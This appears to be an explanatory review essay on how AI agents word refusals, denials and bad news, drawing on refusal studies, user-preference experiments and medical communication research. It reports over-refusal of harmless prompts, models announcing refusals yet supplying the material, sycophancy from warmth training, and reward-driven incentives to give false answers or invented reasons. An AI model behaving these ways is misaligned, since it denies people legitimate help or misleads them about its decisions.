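# Should AI agents show warmth when refusing or giving bad news, and how could we test it?

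## What do warmth, refusal and bad news mean here?

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks for people as well as answer their questions. An agent may book travel, edit files or handle complaints for a shop. Agents regularly have to give people answers they do not want, such as when they decline a request, pass on an institution's decision, hand someone over to a human, or admit a mistake. Developers have to choose a tone for those moments, and people disagree about how a kind tone affects the reader. It may help readers accept the answer and move on to something better, but it may also falsely reassure them or make the answer harder to notice.

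Suppose an online shop runs such an agent. A customer's headphones stop working 47 days after purchase, and the customer asks for a refund. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase, though the maker's warranty still covers a free repair. The agent could send any of four messages.

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "We will not refund your headphones. You asked 47 days after buying them, and our limit is 30 days. This decision is final. The maker's warranty still covers a free repair, and you can claim it with this form." | "I'm sorry. It is frustrating when headphones fail this soon, and I know you hoped for your money back. We will not refund your headphones. You asked 47 days after buying them, and our limit is 30 days. This decision is final. The maker's warranty still covers a free repair, and you can claim it with this form." |
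| Vague | "Refunds depend on several conditions, including the date of purchase. Other options may apply. See the returns page." | "Thank you for telling us. It is frustrating when headphones fail this soon, and we want every customer to be happy. Refunds depend on several conditions, including the date of purchase. Other options may apply, so do have a look at our returns page." |

The columns differ in warmth and the rows in substance. Substance is what the agent commits to in a message: what it refuses or what has gone wrong, why, whether the answer is final, and what the person can do next. The warm explicit message contains every word of the cold one, so a customer learns the same facts from either. Neither vague message contains a decision. Everything in the warm vague message could be true, and a customer could still reasonably read it and wait for the money.

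Trained readers can distinguish the tone of a refusal from its substance. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scheme for coding language models' refusals. Coders record whether a reply negates the requested action outright and, separately, whether it contains an apology, empathy or disapproval. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies, and their agreement on these features averaged 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because they had designed the scheme themselves, this result shows that people can learn the distinction but is weaker evidence of whether a disappointed customer draws it.

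In ordinary use, tone and substance tend to change together. "I'm afraid we may not be able to refund this" is gentler than "we will not refund this", but it also makes a different claim, because it suggests a refund is still possible. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of language models and political questions, describes a range of ways to soften a message, from hedging to leaving out the unwelcome statement altogether. Softening can also change the reason given. In *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, Fang and Zhao (2026) asked 100 Chinese university students to write refusals, and the students mostly gave reasons outside their own control. Earlier work reviewed in the paper suggests why, since "my car broke down" provokes less anger than "I didn't want to go". But the reason for a refusal is part of its substance, and a writer who chooses a reason because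 it sounds gentle may give the wrong one. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) question the assumption, common among developers, that a model's style can change without changing its substance. Anyone who compares tones therefore has to check the meaning as well. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which varied the politeness of AI players in a game of hidden roles, had people review both.

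### Warmth as perceived intent

Warmth has a more exact meaning in social psychology than niceness. The stereotype content model, a theory of how people form impressions, holds that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, ties warmth to perceived intent, including friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, and competence to perceived ability, including intelligence, skill and efficacy. In research the paper reviews, the two dimensions account for 82% of the variance in how people perceive everyday social behaviour. People seem to judge warmth first and give it more weight. The paper offers an evolutionary reason, which is that a stranger's intentions matter before their ability to act on them.

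Ibrahim and colleagues apply the idea to language models, defining a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. Warmth in an agent's message is thus wording that leads the reader to infer good intentions and care, such as acknowledging a feeling or expressing regret, whether or not the agent has those intentions or cares. Because this definition depends on what the reader infers, a message full of kind phrases would not be warm if customers took it for a script.

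*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants. When people wrote freely about systems such as Siri or Netflix's recommender, about 9% of the content concerned warmth and 11% competence. Participants saw systems as warmer when the systems' interests aligned with human ones, and as more competent when they worked without human direction. The refund agent works for the shop, and when it denies a refund, the shop's interests conflict with the customer's. Some of the coldness the customer perceives may come from that conflict, which kinder wording would not remove.

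Two further findings about how people judge each other have opposite implications for a kind refusal. Fiske and colleagues report that observers treat unkind behaviour as more revealing than kind behaviour, because kindness may only reflect what the situation demands, while unkindness is taken as a sign of character. Customer service demands kindness, so a warm sentence may improve a customer's impression of the agent only a little, while a curt one may damage it a lot. The second finding is the halo effect. When people judge an individual, their ratings of warmth and competence tend to rise together, if modestly, so a kind agent might also seem more competent. When people judge social groups, the correlation is often negative, and they see many groups as kind but incapable or capable but cold. It is unclear whether customers judge an AI agent as an individual or as a member of a group, and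 the predicted effect of warmth on trust in its answers depends on which.

*Embodied Digital Technologies*, a study of how people perceive robots and users of prostheses, notes a recurring proposal to revise the model by splitting warmth into morality and sociability. The refund messages show why this split might be useful. The warm, vague message is sociable, but a customer who later discovers the 30-day rule may well think it dishonest.

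### Face, and why a refusal threatens it

A refusal can hurt even when it is fair. Linguists usually explain this by face, the self-image that a person claims in conversation. In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Goffman (1967) defined it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the stance others think he has taken. Someone who asks for a refund takes the stance of a reasonable buyer with a fair claim, and a denial casts doubt on that stance. Goffman held that people must protect other people's face as well as their own. He also saw that this makes them less candid, so the acceptance they grant each other in conversation is often only a working acceptance, lip service to judgements they do not share.

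Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, based a general theory of polite speech on face, having first drawn the theory from Tamil, Tzeltal (a Mayan language) and English. Positive face is the wish to be valued, which they define as the want that one's wants "be desirable to at least some others" (quoted in *Social interaction and face*, a University of Southampton eLanguages teaching page). Negative face is the wish to act freely, or the want that one's actions "be unimpeded by others"; "negative" does not mean bad here. An act that endangers either kind of face is a face-threatening act.

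Li and colleagues explain that a refusal threatens both the requester's wish to be valued, by rejecting what they expected, and their wish to act freely, by blocking what they meant to do. The customer learns that the shop has rejected the claim and is left without the money for another pair of headphones. Remedies can also threaten these wishes. Brown and Levinson count suggestions and advice among the threats to the hearer's freedom, so even the pointer to the warranty form, the most useful sentence in the explicit messages, is a small imposition. An apology threatens the speaker's own positive face.

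Brown and Levinson also set out a speaker's options for such an act. As outlined in the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), the speaker can act on record, making the intent clear, or off record, so that nobody can hold them to a particular intent, or can drop the matter. On record, the speaker can be bald or can add redress, by showing either liking and solidarity or deference. The cold explicit refund message is bald and on record, the warm explicit one is on record with redress, and the warm vague one is largely off record. The cold vague message fits badly because, in the theory, indirectness is itself a courtesy, and this message is indirect but not courteous. An experiment still needs it to show whether customers misread the warm vague message because of its warmth or its vagueness.

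Brown and Levinson claimed to describe universal principles, but linguists who work on Chinese and Polish have objected that the two kinds of face do not fit those societies well. It is also unclear how well the theory applies to machines, because it assumes that speaker and hearer both have a face to protect. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* cites evidence that people use face-saving moves even with robots, which have no self-image to lose. The customer's face is at stake whether a person or an agent refuses the request, so the theory is safer to apply to the customer's face than to the agent's.

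### Four kinds of unwelcome message

The shop's agent could meet all four situations in one conversation. If the customer asks it to backdate the receipt and it declines, that is a refusal, which means an AI declines to do some or all of what someone asked. The answer about the 30-day limit is a denial, an unfavourable decision by an institution that the AI makes or passes on. If the customer then writes that they cannot pay the rent and do not see how to go on, the agent should hand over to a person, which is an escalation. If the agent had told the customer a week earlier that the limit was 60 days, it should also make an error admission, a statement that it made a mistake.

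| Situation | Who made the decision | Whether it can change | What the person needs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI, under rules from its developer or operator | Sometimes, if the person explains or narrows the request | A clear boundary, and whatever harmless help remains |
| Denial | An institution, at times through the AI | Usually only by review or appeal | The reason, whether it is final, and how to contest it |
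| Escalation | The AI or a standing rule, often with a say for the person | Often, since many handovers are optional | Who takes over, when, and what to do until then |
| Error admission | Nobody: a mistake is an event | The mistake cannot, but its effects often can | What went wrong, what it affected, and the repair |

The same kind phrase can therefore mean different things. In a denial, "I'm sorry" expresses regret about a rule that the shop intends to keep. In an error admission, it accepts fault, and the customer may fairly expect some action to follow. Li and colleagues point out that the stated reason for a refusal also affects who gets the blame. A plea of inability puts it on the speaker, an outside rule puts it on the authority behind the rule, and a moral objection puts it on the person who asked. A moral objection suits the request for a false receipt, but it would insult the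 customer making the late refund claim, who has done nothing wrong.

How an agent words a refusal or bad news matters more when the agent can also act. A chatbot that declines to answer changes nothing, and the user can look elsewhere. The refund agent has access to the payment system, so its replies also report what it has or has not done. A customer who misreads them may let the warranty lapse while waiting for money that nobody sent. Even a chatbot's stated refusal may not match what it does. Li and colleagues had to code what each reply delivered and ignore what it announced, because models sometimes declared a refusal and then supplied the material anyway. An agent with the authority to decide can also mislead by blaming "the system" for its own choice. But an agent can also offer more help, such as filling in the warranty claim and asking the customer to confirm it, where a chatbot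 could only mention that a warranty exists. Most of the available experiments study chatbots that answer questions or humans who give bad news, so we can only infer how their results apply to agents that act.

### Three claims that could be false

The dispute about warmth comes down to three effects, each of which an experiment could fail to find.

One claim is that warmth raises overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Suppose the shop allows 90 days for faulty goods and the agent has applied the wrong rule. The claim is false unless more customers accept the mistake after the warm explicit message than after the cold one. If warmth made people accept more answers of every kind, that wouldn't show how well they judge, so researchers also need to count the correct answers people reject. Calibrated reliance combines the two measures.

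If warmth hides substance, customers who read the warm explicit message will be worse at reporting what the agent refused, why, whether the answer is final and what they can do next. Equal scores would refute this claim. A related claim is that a person or a model told to be kind leaves out the bad news. That could be true even if readers understand every warm message that does state the decision, so it must be tested separately, by examining what writers produce.

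The hopeful claim is that warmth raises uptake, the share of people who take the safer option offered. Here, that is the share of customers who send in the warranty form, not the share who say they will. The claim fails if customers are no more likely to send in the form after a warm message than after a cold one, even if they like the warm message much better.

All three could be true, and the first and last may share a cause. If kindness works by making people trust the agent, it should raise uptake when the agent is right and overreliance when the agent is wrong. If it works by helping them save face, it could raise uptake without raising overreliance, because a customer who does not feel insulted has less reason to dispute the answer but no more reason to believe a mistaken one.

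## How do AI models say no, and what do users prefer?

Recent AI models usually refuse harmful requests plainly, with a moral reason and without an apology. Li and colleagues found this pattern by sending 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to copyright infringement. Another model, GPT-5.5, applied their coding scheme to all 3,200 replies. On 100 replies that people had also coded, it agreed closely with them about whether a model had refused and why. It agreed less well about subtler features, such as whether a reply steered the user towards a morally better goal, so the figures for those are less reliable.

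### How models refuse

The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%, and a safety filter seems to have blocked another 2%. In the remaining 77% of cases, they replied but did not do what the user asked. Most of these refusals (70%) blamed the user by giving an ethical reason, such as that the act was harmful or illegal. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% cited a lack of ability.

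Models differed a good deal in whether they gave reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two versions of Llama 3.1 also mostly gave none. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4o and the Llama models came out earlier than most of the others and suggest that their safety training may have been cruder.

Nine in ten refusals turned down the request outright. No model hedged its refusals, and only about 3% of refusals gave an explanation before the "no". A repeat of the test with 13 of the models and a partly new set of 262 prompts produced similar results. Vague refusals like the shop's "refunds depend on several conditions" therefore seem rare when the request is plainly harmful. That may not hold for an agent that passes on a company's decisions, because developers have much stronger reasons to make a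 model decisive about weapons than about refunds.

Apologies have changed the most over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Other friendly wording did not increase to compensate. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the companies wanted firmer refusals or whether the change was a side effect of other training. Not every developer's models changed this way, as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of its refusals. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models compared were GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both companies have since released models that may refuse differently.

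Older refusals were not gentle throughout, even though they apologised. *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tended to open with an apology and then moralise. In OpenAI's refusals, more disapproval and redirection replaced the apology. Refusals from Claude Opus 3, the earliest Anthropic model that Li and colleagues tested, were already strongly disapproving.

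A message can be cold without expressing disapproval. The shop's cold explicit message, for example, gives the customer a decision and a date without judgement. A typical model refusal in this study does express disapproval, so comparing it with a warm refusal would change two things at once. Users might prefer the warm version only because it did not scold them.

Some disapproval may be appropriate. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argued that when a robot rejects a command, the threat to the person's face should be proportional to how serious the violation is. The models that Li and colleagues tested did not follow that rule closely. They did not reserve their strongest disapproval for violent and sexual requests, and they expressed disapproval in about 40% of their refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm.

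Their expressions of concern could also offend users. When one user asked where to stab someone to do the most damage, Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and suggested seeing a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts about harming others. The coding scheme counts this as empathy because the reply expresses concern for the user's welfare. But the reply also implies that the user may be mentally ill, which Li and colleagues argue can be as judgemental as open criticism and could provoke the user to dispute the refusal. Such wording appeared in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes and only 8% of those about hate. A referral may be appropriate for some people who send such requests, but a novelist researching a fight scene would probably find it insulting. Counting caring phrases will therefore sometimes classify a reply as warm when the reader feels accused.

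Models offered practical help more often than kind words. About 55% of refusals offered help with something else, and 39% went on to provide some, such as safer information on the same subject. The coders recorded whether help was present but did not judge its quality. Li and colleagues also did not measure how anyone reacted to the replies, so their warnings about shame and provocation remain predictions.

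### Which refusals users like

Users dislike refusals in general, and the briefest ones most. An early test, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four ways of refusing a request: briefly without a reason, factually, with an opinion, and by diverting the user to something else. One study covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and another covered requests its policies restricted. Participants found the brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting ones.

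In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended this to five strategies, ranging from flat refusal to full help. The table applies them to the customer who asks the shop's agent to backdate a receipt.

| Strategy | What the AI does | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and says no more | "I can't do that." |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives the reason | "I can't change the date, because the receipt would then be false." |
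| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | "I can't change the date, but I can explain how the maker's warranty works." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general, harmless information and withholds the rest, without saying that it is refusing | "A receipt shows the date of purchase, and shops use it to check whether a return is in time." |
| Full compliance | Does everything the user asked | "Here is your receipt with the new date." |

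The 480 participants, all in the United States, each judged eight replies, giving 3,840 judgements. The researchers gave participants a motive to imagine for each request. For a request for classic jokes, for example, the motive might be to compile a light-hearted book or to use the jokes against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, one for each strategy. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

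Participants rated direct refusals lowest. Explained refusals and redirections were in the middle, with explanations rated slightly higher, especially on transparency. Partial compliance was the best-rated form of refusal, lowering positive ratings by less than half as much as a direct refusal. Participants rated full compliance highest, even when the imagined motive was malicious. The motive explained almost none of the variation in ratings, although participants playing a malicious user reacted somewhat more negatively to refusals. Zheng and colleagues could not check how well participants stayed in their roles, and no participant stood to lose anything from a refusal.

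Partial compliance might do well because it gives the user something useful or because it never says no, and the experiment cannot separate the two. If the reason is that it never says no, readers may not notice that the AI withheld anything. A more basic limit is that a chatbot can answer a question in general terms, but an agent either changes the date on a receipt or doesn't. The general reply in the table does not tell the customer whether the date was changed.

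When people choose between replies from real models, they seem much less likely to pick a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two models, and pick the better one or call a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier put 88% of unseen replies in the right category, and Pasch then used it to sort the replies in almost 50,000 comparisons.

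| Type of reply | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caution | 38% | 27% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 4% |

Ties count as neither a win nor a loss, which is why normal answers win only 36% of the time. Users minded an ethical caution much less than an ethical refusal. But part of the penalty for refusing comes from the setting, because users usually saw a refusal next to another model's answer to the same question. The customer who wants a refund talks to only one agent and can't compare its refusal with another agent's approval. Visitors to the site also choose to spend time testing models, so they may care more than most people about getting an answer.

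Pasch's study and that of Zheng and colleagues make different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues compared replies to the same requests and found that participants preferred a refusal with a reason to one without, so their result concerns the value of giving a reason at all. Pasch compared ethical refusals with technical ones, which models give in answer to different requests. A user who asks for today's gold price may accept that the model has no live data, while a user who wants a rude joke may know that the model could write one but won't. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can feel paternalistic because they seem to judge the user's intentions, which fits the idea of a threat to face. But the data cannot show whether users objected to the judgement or to a refusal they thought unnecessary.

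The second explanation must account for some of the penalty. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for unsafe content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Ethical refusals won 7% of comparisons on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged prompts, so people were somewhat more forgiving when the danger was clear but still rarely chose the refusal.

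For ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. A similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt's topic was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher. For technical refusals, only topic match was clearly associated with win rate. Longer refusals have room for a reason, an alternative or a kind phrase, but Pasch did not measure which of these they contained. People comparing replies also tend to favour longer ones, so some of the advantage of length may not be specific to refusals.

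### When refusals are frequent

Most of these studies treat each refusal as a single event, but people who use an agent every day will see many. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a reason still helps when refusals become common. Each of the 599 participants, all in the United States, saw 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prewritten replies. One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw either two or four, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining answers were true and half false, and participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

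The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." A second version also explained that the system could not find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. When refusals were rare (11%), the explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent (22%), satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The benefit of explaining seems to shrink quickly as refusals become more common, though the experiment does not show whether this would also happen over weeks of use.

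Across all the groups that saw refusals, participants liked true answers best, false answers next and refusals least, even when the refusal was explained. They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they had not simply been fooled. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people value a definite answer for its own sake.

Participants also rated the system's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. They disliked individual refusals, but their overall ratings of the system were about the same in all five groups. A developer could therefore miss how much people dislike refusals by looking only at overall ratings, or overestimate the damage to the product by looking only at individual replies.

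These refusals were about missing knowledge, so they didn't imply that anyone was at fault, and the questions had little bearing on participants' lives. A denied refund differs in both respects. The customer may care more about the reason than these participants did, because it can help them decide whether to appeal or use the warranty.

### Why satisfaction is a poor target for training

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which replies they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores therefore affect how the language model refuses.

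Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score replies in each of the five styles to the same requests. The six models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any type of refusal, although users had liked it best. Several gave direct refusals the top score when the prompt included a malicious motive, although users had liked those least. These scores may help explain why the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues also tested rarely used partial compliance. The reward models also differed from each other, with two scoring full compliance highest on prompts that looked harmful, whatever the motive.

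The results of Nahar and colleagues show how bringing reward models closer to what users like could lead AI models to give false answers instead of refusing. In the group that saw no refusals, average satisfaction was 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of those answers were true and half false, and true answers generally scored about 0.75 higher, which puts true answers at about 3.8 and false ones at about 3.0. The best-liked refusals, which were rare and came with a reason, scored 1.91. If these ratings were the model's reward, even an answer certain to be false would score higher than any refusal, and training would push the model to answer every time. For a refusal to score higher when the model has an even chance of being wrong, developers would have to subtract about three points for each false answer.

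A satisfaction rating from the person who asked also cannot measure harm to other people. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues preferred full compliance even when they imagined a malicious purpose. Likewise, the customer who wants a backdated receipt would be happiest with the forgery, but the shop would bear the cost.

Satisfaction also doesn't show whether the reason given for a refusal is true. Nahar and colleagues assigned the two reasons as part of their study design, and neither described anything that had happened inside a model. Rare refusals with one of these invented reasons still scored 0.68 points higher. A model trained on such ratings would learn to give reasons people like, whether or not they were the real ones. If an agent did this, a customer could end up arguing about the wrong rule.

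The ratings of people who most want certainty may push training further toward guessing. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Participants who scored high saw less difference in accuracy between true and false answers, and they rated the system that never refused more highly than the systems that sometimes did. A product that adapted to their ratings would therefore give more guesses to the people least able to spot bad ones.

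User ratings can still be useful. Refusals of harmless prompts have especially low win rates on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that a bad rating can be a sign of a mistaken refusal. Ratings can also help developers choose between two wordings once they have decided, on other grounds, that the AI should refuse and what it should tell the user. Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether answers are correct, whether refusals are appropriate and how users feel about them. A developer who does this can favor the refusals users like better without rewarding the model for refusing less.

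### Has anyone tested warmth alone?

The studies of user preference mostly varied what a refusal contained. Wester and colleagues compared four styles that differed in their reasons and in whether they pointed the user elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues compared five strategies that differed in how much help the user got. Pasch measured length and topic, and left tone and politeness to later research. Nahar and colleagues kept the wording flat and changed only the reason and the number of refusals. From these results, a developer can reasonably expect the shop's customer to prefer a message with a reason and a pointer to the warranty. The results do not show whether adding "I'm sorry, I know you hoped for your money back" would help.

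No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how users respond to the same AI refusal with and without added empathy. Several come close, but each also changes something else.

The most relevant study is *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), in which people rated written scenes where a robot receives a risky order. In one scene, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. In the empathic refusal, the robot says it is worried that this is unsafe and could harm itself or others. In the constructive refusal, it says it cannot lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly to move it. Participants rated the constructive refusals as the safest and most trustworthy, and the empathic ones as the most empathic.

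This is weak evidence that usefulness beats warmth, because the two replies also differ in substance. Only the constructive reply says outright that the robot will not lift the crate and offers the supervisor a way to get it moved. The empathic reply expresses the robot's own worry and says nothing about how the supervisor might feel, so it is not warm in the way that the shop's message is. Kuzmenko and Shvai also built a simulation in which robots learn when to refuse, and it includes a neutral refusal with an explanation. Comparing people's reactions to that refusal and to the same one with empathy added would come much closer to isolating warmth. The simulation cannot supply this evidence, because the researchers programmed the simulated humans' reactions from the ratings and gave the robots a bonus for empathic or constructive refusals.

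Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) varied politeness more directly in an earlier laboratory study, *What a Thing to Say!* Their 31 participants played a worker who asks a robot to do something improper while a teammate is out of the room, such as handing over the code the teammate needs to collect their pay. The robot gave one of four replies based on Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies: a blunt condemnation; a formal reply with an apology and a reminder of the team's rules; a chummy, slightly sarcastic reply beginning "Hey friend"; or the vague "What a thing to say."

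In a study by Mott and colleagues, 31 participants from one university community found the direct, formal wording more effective and more appropriate than the indirect, informal wording. The formal reply included an apology, which suggests that apologizing need not weaken a refusal. The result also suggests that a familiar tone may be a poor way for a machine to show kindness. But the chummy and vague replies never clearly refused, so participants may have been reacting to the lack of a clear answer. The chummy reply was also passive-aggressive, which few people would call warm. Given the small, narrow sample, the study is more useful for choosing which kinds of politeness to test than for determining the effects of warmth.

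Preferences about tone may also vary too much for one tone to suit everyone. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) showed 22 creative writers refusals of ordinary writing requests in five tones: standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational and critical. The refusals also varied in whether they explained the AI's limits, called the request inappropriate or suggested other activities. The writers' reactions depended on the stage of their work, their beliefs about writing and the role they wanted the AI to play. Qin and colleagues conducted in-depth interviews and did not estimate the average effect of any tone, but their work suggests that an average could hide opposite reactions, since the same sentence might comfort some users and irritate others.

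Nahar and colleagues also provide indirect evidence on how far warmth might affect other judgements. They collected overall ratings of their question-answering system, covering warmth (such as "friendly" and "likable"), competence (such as "intelligent" and "efficient"), trust and usefulness. The ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one score. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not vary how kind the system was.

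The closest commercial evidence comes from research on customer complaints. The University of South Florida (2026) reported three experiments on customer-service chatbots, one of which used a live language model. Customers reacted worse when the chatbots acknowledged and mirrored their negative emotions after something had gone wrong. Dezhi Yin, a co-author of the study, said that empathy from a chatbot "can feel intrusive and undermine trust". The shop's customer with the broken headphones is in a similar position, and the warm refund message also acknowledges the customer's frustration: "It is frustrating when headphones fail this soon." But the message includes an apology and a clear decision too, and either might change how the customer takes that sentence.

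## What has medicine learned about giving bad news and refusing requests?

Medical researchers have added a few kind sentences to bad news, kept the medical facts the same, and compared how people react. This kind of experiment is missing for AI refusals. Other researchers have recorded how doctors turn down requests for drugs and scans. Not all the results apply to AI agents, because the speakers are human and the news is usually far worse than a refused refund.

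### The SPIKES protocol

Until about 1970, most physicians thought it inhumane to tell patients they had cancer. By the late 1970s most did tell them, and the difficulty became how to do it. In *SPIKES*, Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000) proposed a six-step protocol named after the initials of its steps.

| Step | What the doctor does | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Rehearses, finds a private place, sits down and silences the pager | – |
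| Perception | Asks what the patient already knows or believes | "What have you been told about your medical situation so far?" |
| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to hear | "How would you like me to give the information about the test results?" |
| Knowledge | Warns that bad news is coming, then gives it in plain words and small portions | "Unfortunately I've got some bad news to tell you" |
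| Empathy | Responds to the patient's emotion | "I wish the news were better." |
| Strategy and summary | Agrees a plan with the patient | – |

Kind wording comes just before the news and again after it. The doctor first warns the patient that bad news is coming, which may soften the shock and help the patient take in what follows. The doctor then states the facts in plain words, such as "spread" instead of "metastasized", and checks that the patient has understood. The doctor turns to the patient's feelings only after that, by watching for an emotion, identifying it and its cause, and saying something that connects the two. In an example from Baile and colleagues, the doctor says that the chemotherapy doesn't seem to be working and that the tumour has grown. The patient cries. The doctor moves closer, offers a tissue, waits, and says, "I know that this isn't what you wanted to hear."

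In the shop's warm refund message, the agent calls the failure frustrating before it gives the decision. The customer has not yet reacted, so the agent is guessing at the feeling. An agent that followed SPIKES would instead ask what the customer knew about the 30-day limit, give a brief warning, state the decision, and save its sympathy for the customer's reply.

The protocol is partly meant to ensure that doctors deliver the news at all. Baile and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tesser and others, who found that people with bad news to deliver feel anxious and responsible and fear that the listener will think badly of them. They are therefore reluctant to speak, especially when the listener already seems upset. Doctors who feel this way may avoid the subject or sound more hopeful than the facts allow. According to CancerNetwork, Buckman told a cancer conference that the idea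 was to "put space between us (the messenger) and the message" so that the doctor can support the patient despite the bad news.

The evidence that Baile and colleagues offer for the SPIKES protocol is about doctors, not patients. Oncologists, trainees and medical students who had learned SPIKES reported more confidence in giving bad news. At a 1998 conference session, 95% of those who answered said the protocol made sense to them, and 52% expected the empathy step to be the hardest. A confident doctor may explain things better, but these figures do not show that patients understood more or felt less distress.

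Twenty years later, van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of how doctors tell patients with incurable cancer what to expect (*The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, 2020). They noted that existing guidelines rested mostly on descriptive studies or expert consensus. Their review left out trials of communication training, so it does not show whether teaching doctors a protocol like SPIKES benefits patients. It does include experiments on reassuring sentences, which are one part of such protocols.

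### What a few kind sentences do

Researchers cannot ethically give real patients terrible news coldly just to compare the effects, so they use filmed scenes instead. *Effective Information Provision About the Side Effects of Treatment for Malignant Lymphoma* (Labrie, van Dulmen and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Actors play a scripted consultation, the researchers change chosen lines, and viewers, known as analogue patients, imagine themselves in the patient's place.

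*Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?* (Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues, 1999) reports the best-known experiment of this type. The researchers randomly assigned 123 breast cancer survivors and 87 women without cancer to watch one of two videos in which an oncologist describes treatment options. The videos were the same, except that the second had two added segments in which the oncologist acknowledged the patient's worries, treated her feelings as valid and offered support. Both videos made viewers anxious, but anxiety afterwards averaged 40 among women who saw the added segments and 45 among those who didn't, on a scale from 20 to 80.

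Viewers who saw the added segments also rated the doctor higher on wanting what was best for the patient and on encouraging questions, which looks like the halo effect. But compassion did not change which treatment viewers chose, and both groups remembered rather little of the information. If warmth raises uptake by making people more willing to follow a speaker they like, it might have shifted treatment choices here. However, the choices were imaginary, and the doctor described the options without urging any one of them.

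A 2013 experiment by Van Vliet and colleagues closely resembles the comparison of the four refund messages. Van der Velden and colleagues report that 104 women, about half of whom had or had survived breast cancer, watched versions of a consultation about moving from curative to palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life. The versions varied in whether the doctor gave figures, such as the chance of surviving two years, and, separately, in whether the doctor assured the patient that the hospital would go on caring for her.

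Figures made viewers less uncertain, more satisfied and more confident that they could cope, but had no clear effect on anxiety. Reassurance improved all four. Figures and reassurance together gave the best results, though their advantage for anxiety fell just short of statistical significance. This counts against the idea that a speaker has to be vague to be kind. But even the version without figures told the patient that her cancer was incurable, so it was much clearer than the shop's vague messages. Women who habitually seek out detailed information became more anxious and uncertain after hearing figures than other women did, although one would expect them to welcome figures.

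### Do people remember more when the doctor is kind?

Patients forget roughly 40% to 80% of what their oncologist tells them, according to Labrie and colleagues. One explanation is that the shock of bad news narrows attention, so that the patient hears the diagnosis and little after it. If so, a doctor who calms the patient should also help her remember. If warmth instead obscures the information, patients should remember less of a warm consultation.

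Sep and colleagues (2014), in *The power of clinicians' affective communication*, tested the first idea on 50 healthy women. Each woman watched one of two versions of a video in which a doctor said that the cancer was incurable, then explained life expectancy and treatment. In one version, the doctor added reassurance during the explanation. Skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal that rises with sweating, increased in both groups when the doctor gave the bad news. Arousal then fell faster among the women who heard the reassurance, and they recalled significantly more of the information.

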